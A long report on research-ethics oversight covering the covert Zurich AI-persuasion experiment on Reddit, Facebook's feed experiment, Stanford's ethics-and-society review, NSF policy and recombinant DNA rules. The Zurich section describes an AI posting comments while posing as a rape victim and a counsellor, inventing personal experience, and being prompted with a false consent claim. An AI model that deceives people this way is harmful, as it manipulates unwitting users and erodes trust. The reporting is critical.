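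In 1991 more than a dozen federal agencies adopted the same regulations on human subjects, known as the Common Rule. It requires an IRB to have at least five members, including at least one who works mainly outside science and at least one who has no other connection with the institution. Members with a conflicting interest in a study cannot take part in reviewing it. The board can approve a study, require changes, reject it, or halt it if it departs from the approved plan, and the institution's officials cannot overrule a rejection. Researchers therefore do not have the final say, but outsiders have limited influence, since a single unaffiliated member can satisfy the rule and the others may all work for the institution that wants the research to go ahead.

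### The experiment

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta". The forum's rules ban AI-generated comments.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, anonymous researchers posted AI-generated comments on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView without telling its users or moderators. According to their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*, software selected new posts that a language model could answer without knowing about recent events, and assigned each post at random to one of three conditions. In the first, the model saw only the post. In the second, it also received a profile of the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the person's last 100 posts and comments. The third used a model trained on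 earlier comments that had won deltas, which users award to comments that change their view.

For each post, the software generated 16 replies, and a model acting as judge picked a winner through a knockout tournament. An account posted the winning reply after a delay of 10 minutes to three hours. The researchers say they read every comment first to make sure it was harmless.

Some of the comments that passed this check used invented identities. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses an archive of the comments that Reddit later let the forum's moderators release. The AI claimed an identity in 43% of the comments and appealed to personal experience,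 which it did not have, in 65%.

Published counts of the comments differ. The archive contains 1,532 comments from 33 accounts, while The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783. The draft paper reports 1,061 posts that received a reply.

When instructing the model that profiled users, the researchers also falsely claimed that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", and told the model not to worry about ethics or privacy. The prompt appears in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. It concerned only the profiling, although Jaidka and Ahmed write that the researchers told the AI to disregard ethics when persuading people.

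### How persuasive the comments were

The draft paper reports these results.

| Condition | Comments that won a delta | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Post only | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Post and personal profile | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Model trained on winning comments | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human baseline | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The researchers concluded that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as people's. They randomly assigned which kind of AI replied to a post, but not whether a person or an AI did, which weakens the comparison. The human baseline also includes every direct reply to a post, however careless, whereas each AI comment had been chosen over 15 other candidates.

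The researchers also left out posts that users later deleted, which reduced the sample from 1,061 to 478. If people who changed their minds were less likely to delete their posts, this would have inflated the success rate. In the worst case, where none of the deleted posts produced a delta, the AI's overall rate would fall from about 15% to between 6% and 7%, assuming the three groups were of similar size. That is still more than twice the human baseline, and counting deleted posts might lower the human figure too. The AI was probably more persuasive than the typical commenter, but the experiment does not establish by how much.

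Random assignment does allow a fair comparison between the AI conditions. Profiling people, the most intrusive step in the experiment, raised the success rate by only one percentage point, well within the range of chance. The researchers could not have known this beforehand, and earlier studies had suggested that personal information would help.

### Two accounts of the approval

The draft paper states that the University of Zurich's ethics committee approved the study. However, a university spokesperson told 404 Media that the ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had considered the study "exceptionally challenging" and had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The spokesperson added that such assessments "are recommendations that are not legally binding" and that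 the researchers were responsible for carrying out the project.

Both sides could be describing the same opinion. The *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020), the ethics committee's rules of procedure, allows the committee to give a positive opinion on condition that the researchers make certain changes. Such an opinion would be easy to report as approval. The researchers, however, later admitted that they had broken the forum's rule against AI comments, and they told the participants nothing until the experiment was over.

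The committee could not enforce its advice, because nothing in its rules of procedure lets it stop a study or penalise a researcher. Swiss law requires ethics approval for research on diseases or on the structure and functioning of the human body. The University of Zurich's *UZH Policy on the Ethical Review of Research Projects Involving Human Subjects* (2018) states that the law does not require review of other studies, but that funders and publishers often do. The project's manager is responsible for arranging a review. Most of the committee's members are professors in the faculty whose research it reviews. One member must come from outside that faculty, but can belong to another faculty of the university.

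LMU Munich has an arrangement similar to Zurich's. In *Instructions on submitting an application* (2024), the social science faculty describes its ethics committee as a voluntary service that leaves researchers responsible for their projects.

Researchers may describe a doubtful plan more openly to an advisory committee because it cannot block the plan, and such a committee does less damage when it is mistaken. Advice may be enough for a researcher who sincerely wants to know whether a plan is ethical. But when following the advice would spoil the study, as complying with the forum's rules would have done here, the researcher has a strong interest in finding it unpersuasive. The researcher can also truthfully tell a journal that a committee reviewed the study, and the journal may never learn what the committee advised.

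### Consequences

The researchers wrote to the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. According to the moderators, the faculty's ethics commission replied that it had investigated and that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. It also said that it had no power to block publication, and that doing so would be disproportionate because the project "yields important insights" and the risks were minimal. This was a mild response to a study that the commission had singled out as exceptionally challenging.

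The moderators told the forum's users about the experiment on 26 April. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish. The university said the decision was their own, but the timing suggests that public anger and the threat of legal action persuaded them after the moderators' complaint had failed to.

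It also became unclear who was accountable for the experiment. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that a university employee had submitted it to the committee in April 2024 as one of four studies, and the only one with AI bots. The university said that the lead researcher left that September, before the experiment began, and that no Zurich researchers or students took part while it was running. This is hard to reconcile with the formal warning, unless the university warned someone who had left or someone other than the lead researcher. Zurich's data protection commissioner, Dominika Blonski, was concerned that the profiling might have broken the law. But Blonski did not know whether the university or private individuals had run the study, so had not opened a formal investigation.

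The university announced its own inquiry but does not seem to have published the result. It also promised that the committee would review studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments. The University of Lausanne, in a digest of the Swiss press, reports a promise of "firmer recommendations", which would still not be binding.

Some of the faculty's current rules would apply to a study like this one. The University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), a guide for applicants, requires researchers who deceive participants to tell them about the deception immediately after collecting the data. If the researchers collected the data covertly, they also need the participants' written consent to use it. The committee does not register studies that have already begun.

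Researchers still decide for themselves whether to apply for ethics review. The University of Zurich's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026) is a self-assessment form with a question about whether the study fits the norms of the participants' community or platform. Its notes allow researchers to depart from local rules if they weigh and justify the ethical implications. An application is "recommended" if they answer yes to this question or to the one about people taking part unknowingly. What appears to be an earlier version, the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences Ethics Committee's *Checklist to Self-Assess Studies Concerning Their Ethical Safety* (2022), had no question about platforms but required an application after any yes. It is unclear when or why the wording changed.

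### Whether the deception was necessary

The researchers argued that telling people about the AI would have made the study impossible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. They later apologised and said they regretted the discomfort they had caused.

Ethics committees sometimes allow studies without consent. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst lists the usual conditions: the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is worth the intrusion. Researchers must also explain the study to participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would also have required the moderators' permission, much as researchers ask a school before studying its pupils. She thinks an AI posing as a trauma therapist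 would probably have failed the low-risk condition.

But Hurst also admitted that she might not have foreseen such a thing if she had been on the committee. This is a problem for binding review too, because a committee approves a plan and a language model can produce comments that nobody planned. Someone has to check what the model writes during the experiment. In Zurich the researchers did this themselves, and they judged comments from a fictional rape victim to be harmless.

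Other scholars were harsher. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, worried that people may stop debating on the forum if they suspect their opponents are bots. Dominique Sprumont, president of a cantonal research ethics commission in Switzerland, also criticised the quality of the science, telling Swissinfo that "bad science is bad ethics". The study's methods were not careless, since the researchers had preregistered it and randomised its conditions, but their most striking claim relies on the weakest comparison in the study.

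Later experiments weaken the argument that such research needs unwitting participants. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited American voters to use a chatbot the researchers had built. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions. For eight weeks, one version quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Participants knew they were in a study but not that the chatbot was trying to change their minds.

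The hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. This suggests that AI persuasion works much better when people are already having an argument, which is what members of r/changemyview go there to do. Success rates on the forum may therefore be of little use in predicting how well AI persuades people elsewhere on the internet.

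Velez and colleagues answered a slightly different question from the Zurich researchers, because they did not test a machine posing as a person and because people who know they are in a study may behave differently. OpenAI had already tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of r/changemyview discussions. This avoided deceiving the forum's users, but it could not show whether the original posters would have changed their minds.

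Researchers can also obtain consent for studies of more harmful persuasion. Participants in the experiments reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) knew they were talking to an AI and that what it told them might be inaccurate. Everyone exposed to arguments for a conspiracy received a correction before leaving.

### Facebook's experiment

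An earlier dispute about secret experiments had involved no ethics board. For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 users saw in their news feeds. It hid some positive posts by friends from one group and some negative ones from another, then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand. A Facebook data scientist and two academics, one of them Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University, published the results in 2014.

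The paper treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Cornell's IRB did not review the experiment. The university said that Facebook had run it independently and that Hancock had seen only the results, never data on identifiable individuals, and so was not engaged in human-subjects research under the rules. Facebook, as a private company using its own money, had no duty to consult an IRB. The journal published an expression of concern about consent but agreed that the Common Rule did not apply. According to Swissinfo, Facebook later admitted that it had conducted the study the wrong way.

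Some scholars thought the anger was excessive. In a 2014 comment in *Nature*, the bioethicist Michelle Meyer and five colleagues, with the support of more than two dozen other ethicists, argued that the Facebook study was not an egregious breach of ethics or law. Facebook already filtered every user's feed, and nobody knew which way of filtering was better for users. Meyer and colleagues warned that a backlash against published experiments would encourage companies to keep their experiments secret.

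That argument is fairly strong for Facebook but harder to apply to Zurich. Facebook varied something it was already doing, while the Zurich researchers introduced invented people into a forum that banned AI comments. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article suggested that the study might have added little harm if the forum was already full of bots, but the draft paper contains no evidence that it was. The warning about secrecy applies to both cases. The public learned of the Zurich experiment because the researchers told the moderators, which somebody running a covert influence campaign would not have done.

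### Why most machine learning research never reaches a board

The Common Rule covers research that the participating federal agencies conduct or fund. Many universities apply similar standards to their other studies, and separate regulations cover trials of drugs and medical devices. Outside these cases, a company that pays for its own research can usually experiment on its users without IRB review. This is a large gap because companies do much of the leading work in machine learning.

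University researchers often fall outside the rule for a different reason. Under the rule, a human subject is a living person whom researchers interact with to get information about that person, or whose identifiable private information they use. If the team with the loan model at the start of this report worked only from records without names, it would have no human subjects, even though a bank might later use the model to refuse credit to thousands of people. Workers who label data for a model may not count as subjects either, if the researchers want their labels and not information about them.

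Other studies involve human subjects but fit one of the rule's exemptions, such as the one for certain research using publicly available information. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), researchers analysed 73,093 online posts about people's experiences with an AI agent. Their university's board ruled the study exempt because the posts were public and the researchers did not contact the people who wrote them. The researchers removed usernames and links anyway. Jaidka and Ahmed likewise describe their analysis of the Zurich comments as exempt, because machines had written the comments and the study used no personally identifiable information.

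Participants in exempt studies can still have protections. The boards at Yale and Columbia declared the study by Velez and colleagues exempt, and MIT's did the same for the experiments on conspiracy beliefs, in which participants gave consent and received corrections. Researchers who can declare their own work exempt also have an obvious conflict of interest. The US office that oversees the Common Rule recommends that institutions not give researchers this authority, but the rule does not forbid it.

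Even when a board reviews a machine learning study, it looks mainly at risks to the participants. Under the Common Rule, boards "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as the effects of the research on public policy. This limit is reasonable because a board that could reject a study for its political implications might suppress findings that its members disliked.

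The limit applies only to risks, though, because the same paragraph tells boards to weigh the risks to subjects against the importance of the knowledge a study may produce. Under this rule, a board reviewing the Zurich experiment could have counted a better understanding of AI persuasion as a benefit, but could not have considered the risk that propagandists would copy the method. It is also unclear whether the rule would have allowed the board to consider the damage to trust on the forum, since that harm falls on a community as well as on individual participants. Stanford University has tried to fill part of this gap by making a review of harms to society a condition of some research funding.

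## Stanford's ethics review as a condition of funding

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) started in 2020. Researchers who want a grant from the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) must first explain how their project could harm society and what they will do about it. In the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, the computer scientist Michael Bernstein traces the idea to an email about a rejected grant application. In the email, the philosopher Debra Satz remarked that institutional review boards (IRBs) look at risks to human subjects, not to human society. Bernstein and Satz founded the ESR with the political scientist Margaret Levi and the bioethicist David Magnus. They tied it to funding because most AI research at Stanford never goes before an IRB, but researchers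 often need money.

### From proposal to grant

*Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. Applicants attach a statement of a page or more to their proposal. They describe the most important risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then set out principles that researchers in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their own design applies them. The founders added this second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

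HAI judges the scientific merit of the proposals as usual, then sends only those it wants to fund to a faculty ethics panel. At least two panellists read each proposal, including one from its broad field and one with a different perspective. The first panel drew on nine departments, including anthropology, computer science, medicine and philosophy. Each panellist writes comments and scores their level of concern from 1 to 5. Applicants do not see the score. The panel meets to discuss the proposals that worry it most and decides which to clear at once.

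All applicants receive the comments, without the panellists' names. Only those whose proposals the panel has not cleared must reply. One of the ESR's chairs passes their reply to the panellists and sends back a response, which can take several rounds. Once the ESR is satisfied, it recommends the project and HAI releases the money. If the ESR and the applicants cannot agree, the ESR can recommend against funding, but HAI makes the final decision, and without its agreement the panel can only delay the grant.

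### A tool for predicting toxicity

In a letter to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), Stanford HAI (2024) describes a team that proposed an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. The examples of risks on the ESR's form helped the team realise that somebody could use the same algorithm to develop poisons. The team promised to publicise the tool's proper uses and to monitor how people used it.

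The panellists urged the team to do more, because the tool would attract malicious users. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. They then voluntarily went back to the ESR for advice, and the ESR began to develop a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

The panel could raise the problem while the team was still free to decide what to build and who could use it, whereas a conference reviewer would have seen the tool only after the team had built it. Stanford HAI does not report which safeguards the team adopted, so this is better evidence that the review made people think than that it made the tool safer.

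The panel has also accepted a weaker commitment. Another team planned to detect stress at work without invasive sensors, and recognised that oppressive employers might use the technology to watch their staff. When the panel asked for specific protections, the team explained how it would protect its data but not what would happen once a company sold the product. The team then promised to explain the design's privacy features in every paper it published, and the panel accepted this. The promise may influence other researchers, but it doesn't restrict employers who buy the product.

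### Whether the review changed projects

In its first year the ESR reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It sent back 16 of them (39%) for further discussion, including all six for large grants. It eventually supported all 41, although at least one panellist had wanted to veto several.

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 seed grants. They left out the large grants, whose teams all had to discuss their plans further with the panel. They received answers from 23 projects, and the published counts add up to 26 people. They also arranged interviews of 30 to 60 minutes with 16 people from 15 projects. The interviewers were not among the faculty running the ESR or the grant programme.

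In the survey, 15 of the 26 respondents (58%) said that the ESR had influenced the design of their project, though five of the 15 only "somewhat" agreed. The version of the paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, *Ethics and society review*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the 58%. The share was four out of six (67%) among people whose proposals the panel had sent back and 11 out of 20 (55%) among the rest. These numbers are too small to show whether the extra rounds of discussion achieved anything beyond what applicants gained from writing the statement and reading the comments.

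The interviews produced a lower figure. Only four of the 16 interviewees could name a concrete change they had made, and two of those four described their changes as significant. Six were at an early stage and expected the review to affect their work later. Five reported no changes. The last said the panel's concerns might have made a difference, but the team had already collected the data in question.

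Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI's Negative Impact* (2021) describes one project that changed after ethics review. The civil engineer Sarah Billington wanted to design buildings that sense how their occupants are doing and respond. The review panel worried that employers could use the sensors to monitor staff, a possibility her team had not thoroughly considered. The team began looking at new ways to combine and anonymise the data, and expanded its research into how people do and do not want others to use information about them.

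### The risks applicants missed

In 26 of the 35 seed proposals, panellists raised at least one ethical issue that the applicants had not mentioned. The table gives the number of proposals in which applicants and panellists raised each of the most common concerns.

| Concern | Applicants raised it | Panellists added it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrepresentative data, participants or users | 18 | 6 |
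| Matters for an IRB, such as participants' consent | 14 | 6 |
| Too few perspectives in design and use | 13 | 8 |
| Misuse by malicious people | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society in general | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

The right-hand column counts only points that panellists found missing from the statement, so a low number there does not mean they thought the concern unimportant. Harm to particular groups is the only concern in the table that panellists added more often than applicants raised it. An example would be a tool with technical barriers that keep poorer people from using it. Applicants seem to have known to ask whether their data were representative, but to have thought less about who would suffer if the project went wrong. A panel from other disciplines can help them consider this.

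The counts do not measure how serious the missing risks were. One engineer complained that in its comments the board mostly asked whether the team had thought of various issues, without indicating how important it considered each one.

By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed over 160 proposals, accounting for more than $67 million in research funds, and worked with more than 250 researchers, according to Stanford HAI. Bias came up in 80% of HAI's projects, motivated misuse in 61% and worsening inequities in 60%. These are risks raised during the review, not harms that occurred. The form probably pushes the percentages up, since applicants who read a list of common concerns are likely to write about them. The letter has no new figures for how many projects changed, so the main evidence for that is still the survey and interviews from the first year.

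### How far to trust the results

Bernstein and colleagues designed the process they evaluated, and HAI helped fund the work. The survey respondents had just been through a review required for funding, and they might well apply to HAI again. Both groups therefore had a reason to view the ESR favourably. The team took precautions, including keeping one author, a dean who supervised some of the researchers and panellists, out of the data analysis.

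Bernstein and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not know what the researchers thought about ethics beforehand, and that a few had applied for the grant partly because of the ESR. The study had no comparison group. Research plans change a great deal in a year, and some of the 15 people who credited the ESR with changes might have made them without it.

A better test would not be very difficult. The ESR could choose at random which low-risk applicants receive panellists' comments and which only write a statement. Outsiders could then compare the two groups' research plans without knowing which group each plan came from. The ESR could also send some proposals to two separate panels, as NeurIPS did with its committees. Bernstein and colleagues call for a study of how consistently panellists identify particular concerns.

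Apart from the survey results, one argument for the funding condition is that the ESR reaches everyone who wants the grant, including researchers who would not seek ethics advice voluntarily. One engineer said that the team had spent two hours thinking up bad uses of its technology because it did not want to be embarrassed in front of the panel. Some of the ESR's benefit may therefore come from having to write for a critical reader, before the panel gives any feedback.

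### A panel of colleagues

The panellists are independent of the project but not of the university, so they may later work with the people whose plans they criticise or need those people's support. This is partly why the chairs handle the correspondence after the first comments. Stanford also has an interest in its own reputation. In the survey, 73% of respondents agreed that the ESR had made public criticism of their project less likely. That benefits the university, but a project can attract less criticism without becoming less harmful. The panel had no members from the communities that the research might affect, which Bernstein and colleagues call an obvious limitation.

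A funder can recruit outside reviewers. Under the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme, applicants completed a checklist of ethical issues, and at least two external independent experts then screened the proposals that raised concerns. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* explains that this procedure applied to every proposal the programme was considering for funding, although the European Research Council's own staff generally decided whether a less worrying proposal needed a full screening.

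Of the 26 researchers surveyed at Stanford, 20 agreed that the panel should be stronger and have the power to reject proposals, and only one disagreed. Engineers were more hesitant in the interviews. Some feared that judgements about the good of society would influence judgements of scientific merit, or that a panel would block research on a dangerous subject when the danger was a reason to study it. A medical researcher pointed out that an IRB would be in serious trouble if it approved too many harmful experiments but the ESR would not, and so doubted how much authority the ESR should have. This seems the strongest objection, because a panel that holds others accountable should also have to answer for its own mistakes.

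In response to worries about academic freedom, Bernstein and colleagues say that researchers can still seek funding elsewhere. That is a good answer while only one institute at one university requires such a review, but it would be weaker if all the major funders did.

The ESR also loses most of its influence once HAI has paid the grant. Bernstein and colleagues planned to ask researchers for an update in their annual reports to HAI, which would at least reveal changes of plan. There seem to be no published figures on how many teams kept the promises they made to get their grants.

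### Attempts to extend the idea

In 2021 HAI's associate director, James Landay, expected the ESR to remain part of the institute's grants for the foreseeable future, and it was still operating in November 2024. HAI awarded seven research teams a total of $3.5 million in November 2026, but it is unclear whether they had to complete the ESR. The founders hoped that other universities would copy the ESR and planned to share their materials, but it is not clear that any university has copied it.

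Expanding the review would take a lot of reviewers' time. Magnus said that reviewing 400 or 4,000 proposals would be very different from reviewing 35 or 40. According to NSF's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the foundation receives more than 43,000 proposals a year and makes about 8,300 awards. If it followed Stanford's method and had two people read each proposal it intended to fund, it would need about 16,600 ethics reviews a year. Applicants would have much less extra work. NSF estimates that a proposal takes 120 hours on average, so a two-hour discussion like the engineer's would add less than 2%.

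The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 gave NSF 24 months to introduce a similar policy, requiring proposals to address ethical and societal considerations where applicable. Applicants can either describe foreseeable risks and ways to reduce them or state that none are apparent. NSF's director must evaluate these responses but decides how much they should affect awards. NSF could therefore comply with a requirement not much stronger than the NeurIPS impact statement.

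NSF missed the 24-month deadline. The Federal Register's *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343* (2024), in which NSF asked the public how to carry out the section, appeared on 27 August 2024, 18 days after the deadline. NSF accepted responses until 13 December. In its response, Stanford HAI proposed that applicants, who must already describe their work's benefits to society, also describe its potential harms, and that NSF add one or two people to its existing review panels to assess those harms. Seger (2024) reports in *FASEB Responds to RFI on Implementing CHIPS and Science Act* that a federation of biological societies pointed to methods already in use at the National Institutes of Health.

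NSF does not appear to have introduced the requirement since then. The table of contents of its next draft rulebook, the *Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2024), had no heading for ethical and societal considerations, though another section could have included a requirement. NSF postponed that draft and made interim changes to the older guide. It used these changes to implement a different section of the same Act, which restricts funds for universities that have contracts with Confucius Institutes. NSF has also archived its call for proposals under *Ethical and Responsible Research (ER2)*, a programme that supported studies of what makes research ethical.

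In June 2026 NSF published a new draft of its PAPPG. The most relevant changes, as summarised in Cobb (2026), *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG*, do not include a statement of harms to society. The draft would send funding recommendations to senior leaders for review and let NSF suspend or terminate a grant because of "changes in priorities". A funder can use its control over money to enforce political preferences as easily as ethical standards, which is a reason to want a written standard and reviewers who do not work for the funder.

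The public could comment on the draft until 24 August. NSF (2026) plans another 30-day comment period and aims to issue the final version early to midway through the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

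## Recombinant DNA: rules written by scientists, then opened to outsiders

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, attached safety rules to its grants for genetic engineering more than 40 years before Stanford began its ethics review. The rules began in 1975 as proposals by scientists who wanted to do the experiments. By 1979, people from outside the field had seats on the committees that applied and revised the rules.

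### The pause and the meeting

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In a typical experiment, they cut open a small loop of bacterial DNA called a plasmid, splice in a gene from another species, and put the loop back into a bacterium. As the bacterium divides, it copies the foreign gene along with its own genes. Scientists first reported the technique in 1972.

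Scientists usually put recombinant DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium with strains that live in the human gut. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, July 1974) asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The 11 signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research might never happen. They asked NIH to consider setting up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting of "involved scientists".

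The signatories' letter cites experiments by four of them as examples of what the technique could do. They were therefore giving up some of their own work, but they also chose which work that was.

About 150 people from 15 countries, as well as journalists, attended the meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Only four participants came from outside science. One of them recalls in *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2015) that their job was to warn the scientists how severely society would punish them if a dangerous organism escaped. According to the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the participants agreed that most experiments should go ahead, with precautions that matched the estimated risk.

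### Matching the risk with containment

NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) held its first meeting the day after Asilomar ended. NIH issued the resulting guidelines in June 1976, and they were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. They assigned each permitted type of experiment a level of physical containment. Talbot (1983), in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, describes the four levels:

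| Level | Main precautions |
| --- | --- |
| P1 | The ordinary practices of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | Air flows into the whole laboratory, never out |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets that scientists reach into through gloves, plus further barriers |

Each experiment also needed a level of biological containment, which meant using organisms that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) explains how this worked for *E. coli*. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain, K-12, which does not usually settle in the human gut. EK2 was a weakened version, such as one that needed special nutrients to grow, that had passed laboratory tests. EK3 had also passed tests in animals. The two kinds of containment backed each other up, since a weakened bacterium that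 escaped from the laboratory would probably die.

Scientists at Asilomar had little data when they ranked experiments by risk. They thought DNA from mammals, especially primates, was more likely than other animal DNA to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. Copying random pieces of monkey DNA therefore required a moderate-risk laboratory, while a low-risk one was enough for most frog DNA. The NIH guidelines banned some experiments, such as putting the gene for botulinum toxin into bacteria or deliberately releasing modified organisms.

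The guidelines were compulsory for institutions that took NIH money, and those that breached them could lose their grants. Each university also had a biosafety committee to oversee the work. Fredrickson, NIH's director at the time, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that scientists did not want local committees to second-guess their experiments and preferred to leave decisions to NIH. He adds that they were soon irritated by having to get NIH's approval for every change to a project.

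### Who was missing

The RAC originally had 14 members, all of them scientists. By July 1976 its members included David Hogness, one of the four signatories whose experiments the 1974 letter cites. NIH added two laymen that year at the committee's suggestion, a professor of government and a bioethicist.

The committee also lacked some scientific expertise. Fredrickson regretted that the molecular biologists had not consulted experts on infection, who understood better how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic. Experts at a workshop in June 1977 agreed that inserting foreign DNA could not turn K-12 into a dangerous germ. Outside expertise would have made the rules looser. Scientists who judge their own field can be too strict as well as too lenient, particularly when they are working outside their specialism.

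Fredrickson insisted on a public hearing before approving the rules, although nothing required one and many scientists resented it. The committee's chairman called Fredrickson to report that the rules were ready, then came back dejected and told his colleagues, "He wants to have a public hearing on them."

### The citizens of Cambridge

The most serious challenge came from Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a P3 laboratory. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how Harvard announced a public meeting about the construction in a newspaper's classified section, without mentioning recombinant DNA. Several Harvard biologists objected to the laboratory, and some scientists invited a city councillor to watch the university's internal review. After a local paper ran a cover story, Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had often clashed with Harvard, called public hearings. In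 July 1976 the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended the moratorium by three months.

The council also wanted a review board, and the city manager, James Sullivan, had to choose its members. In a letter to the council, Sullivan (1976) rejected a mixture of supporters and opponents because the two sides would fight over the neutral members. He also rejected a board of scientists, because few had an open mind and because of the problems that arise when "scientists who have a self interest in experimentation" control it. He named nine residents, including a former mayor, a structural engineer and a public health nurse.

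Talbot writes that none of the board's members knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. But one was a doctor certified in infectious diseases, expertise that Fredrickson found missing from NIH's early deliberations. The board was also not entirely neutral. Scheffler describes another member, Sheldon Krimsky, as aligned with Science for the People, a left-wing group whose Cambridge members had raised safety concerns about the research.

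The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. It unanimously recommended allowing the research, with rules slightly stricter than NIH's. The board wrote in its report that, because its membership was broad, the fear that universities might lose grants or researchers was "never an issue in the deliberations". The board had the time and the witnesses to reach an informed decision, though one board cannot prove that lay people will always judge research well.

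In February 1977 the council voted nine to none to make the recommendations law. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) applied the NIH guidelines to everyone in the city, including companies. It banned P4 experiments and required at least EK2 organisms for P3 work. Each institution's biosafety committee had to include an unaffiliated community member approved by the city's Health Policy Board. A new city committee would review proposals and visit laboratories. The city could fine violators $200 a day and close their laboratories.

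Researchers in Cambridge thus lost much of their control over setting the standard, checking compliance and deciding the consequences. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, complained to the provost of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that the city was forbidding research that NIH allowed.

But by 1979 the city's committee had lost too many members to enforce anything, and a 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed the rules. This came to light in 1980, when the biotechnology company Biogen wrote to ask about opening a laboratory.

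### Outsiders on the committees

NIH revised its guidelines in December 1978. The RAC grew to 25 voting members. At least six had to know about law, professional conduct, public attitudes, the environment, public health, occupational health or a related field. The Congressional Research Service (1982) counted six non-biologists among the 14 members who joined that month. The rule did not guarantee six lay members, since a public health doctor would qualify. The other members could also easily outvote these six. The federal health secretary, rather than NIH's director, would now appoint the members.

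Each local biosafety committee had to include at least two people with no other connection to the institution, to represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. An institutional review board needs only one unaffiliated member.

The National Library of Medicine records that Berg and other scientists protested against adding non-scientists to the RAC, fearing that they would not understand the science. There is little sign that the new members held research back. The 1978 revision lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted the safest ones. The RAC then revised the guidelines about every three months, and by 1983 they were even looser.

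Public consultation took time. NIH began revising the guidelines in January 1977 and took two years to finish, during which the old rules barely changed. It sent one 136-page proposal to more than 2,500 people and received 170 responses. Some of the delay was NIH's own fault, because the 1976 guidelines had no procedure for changing them. Under the new procedure, anyone could propose a change. NIH published each proposal at least 30 days before an open RAC meeting, where members of the public could speak.

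### Self-regulation or self-protection

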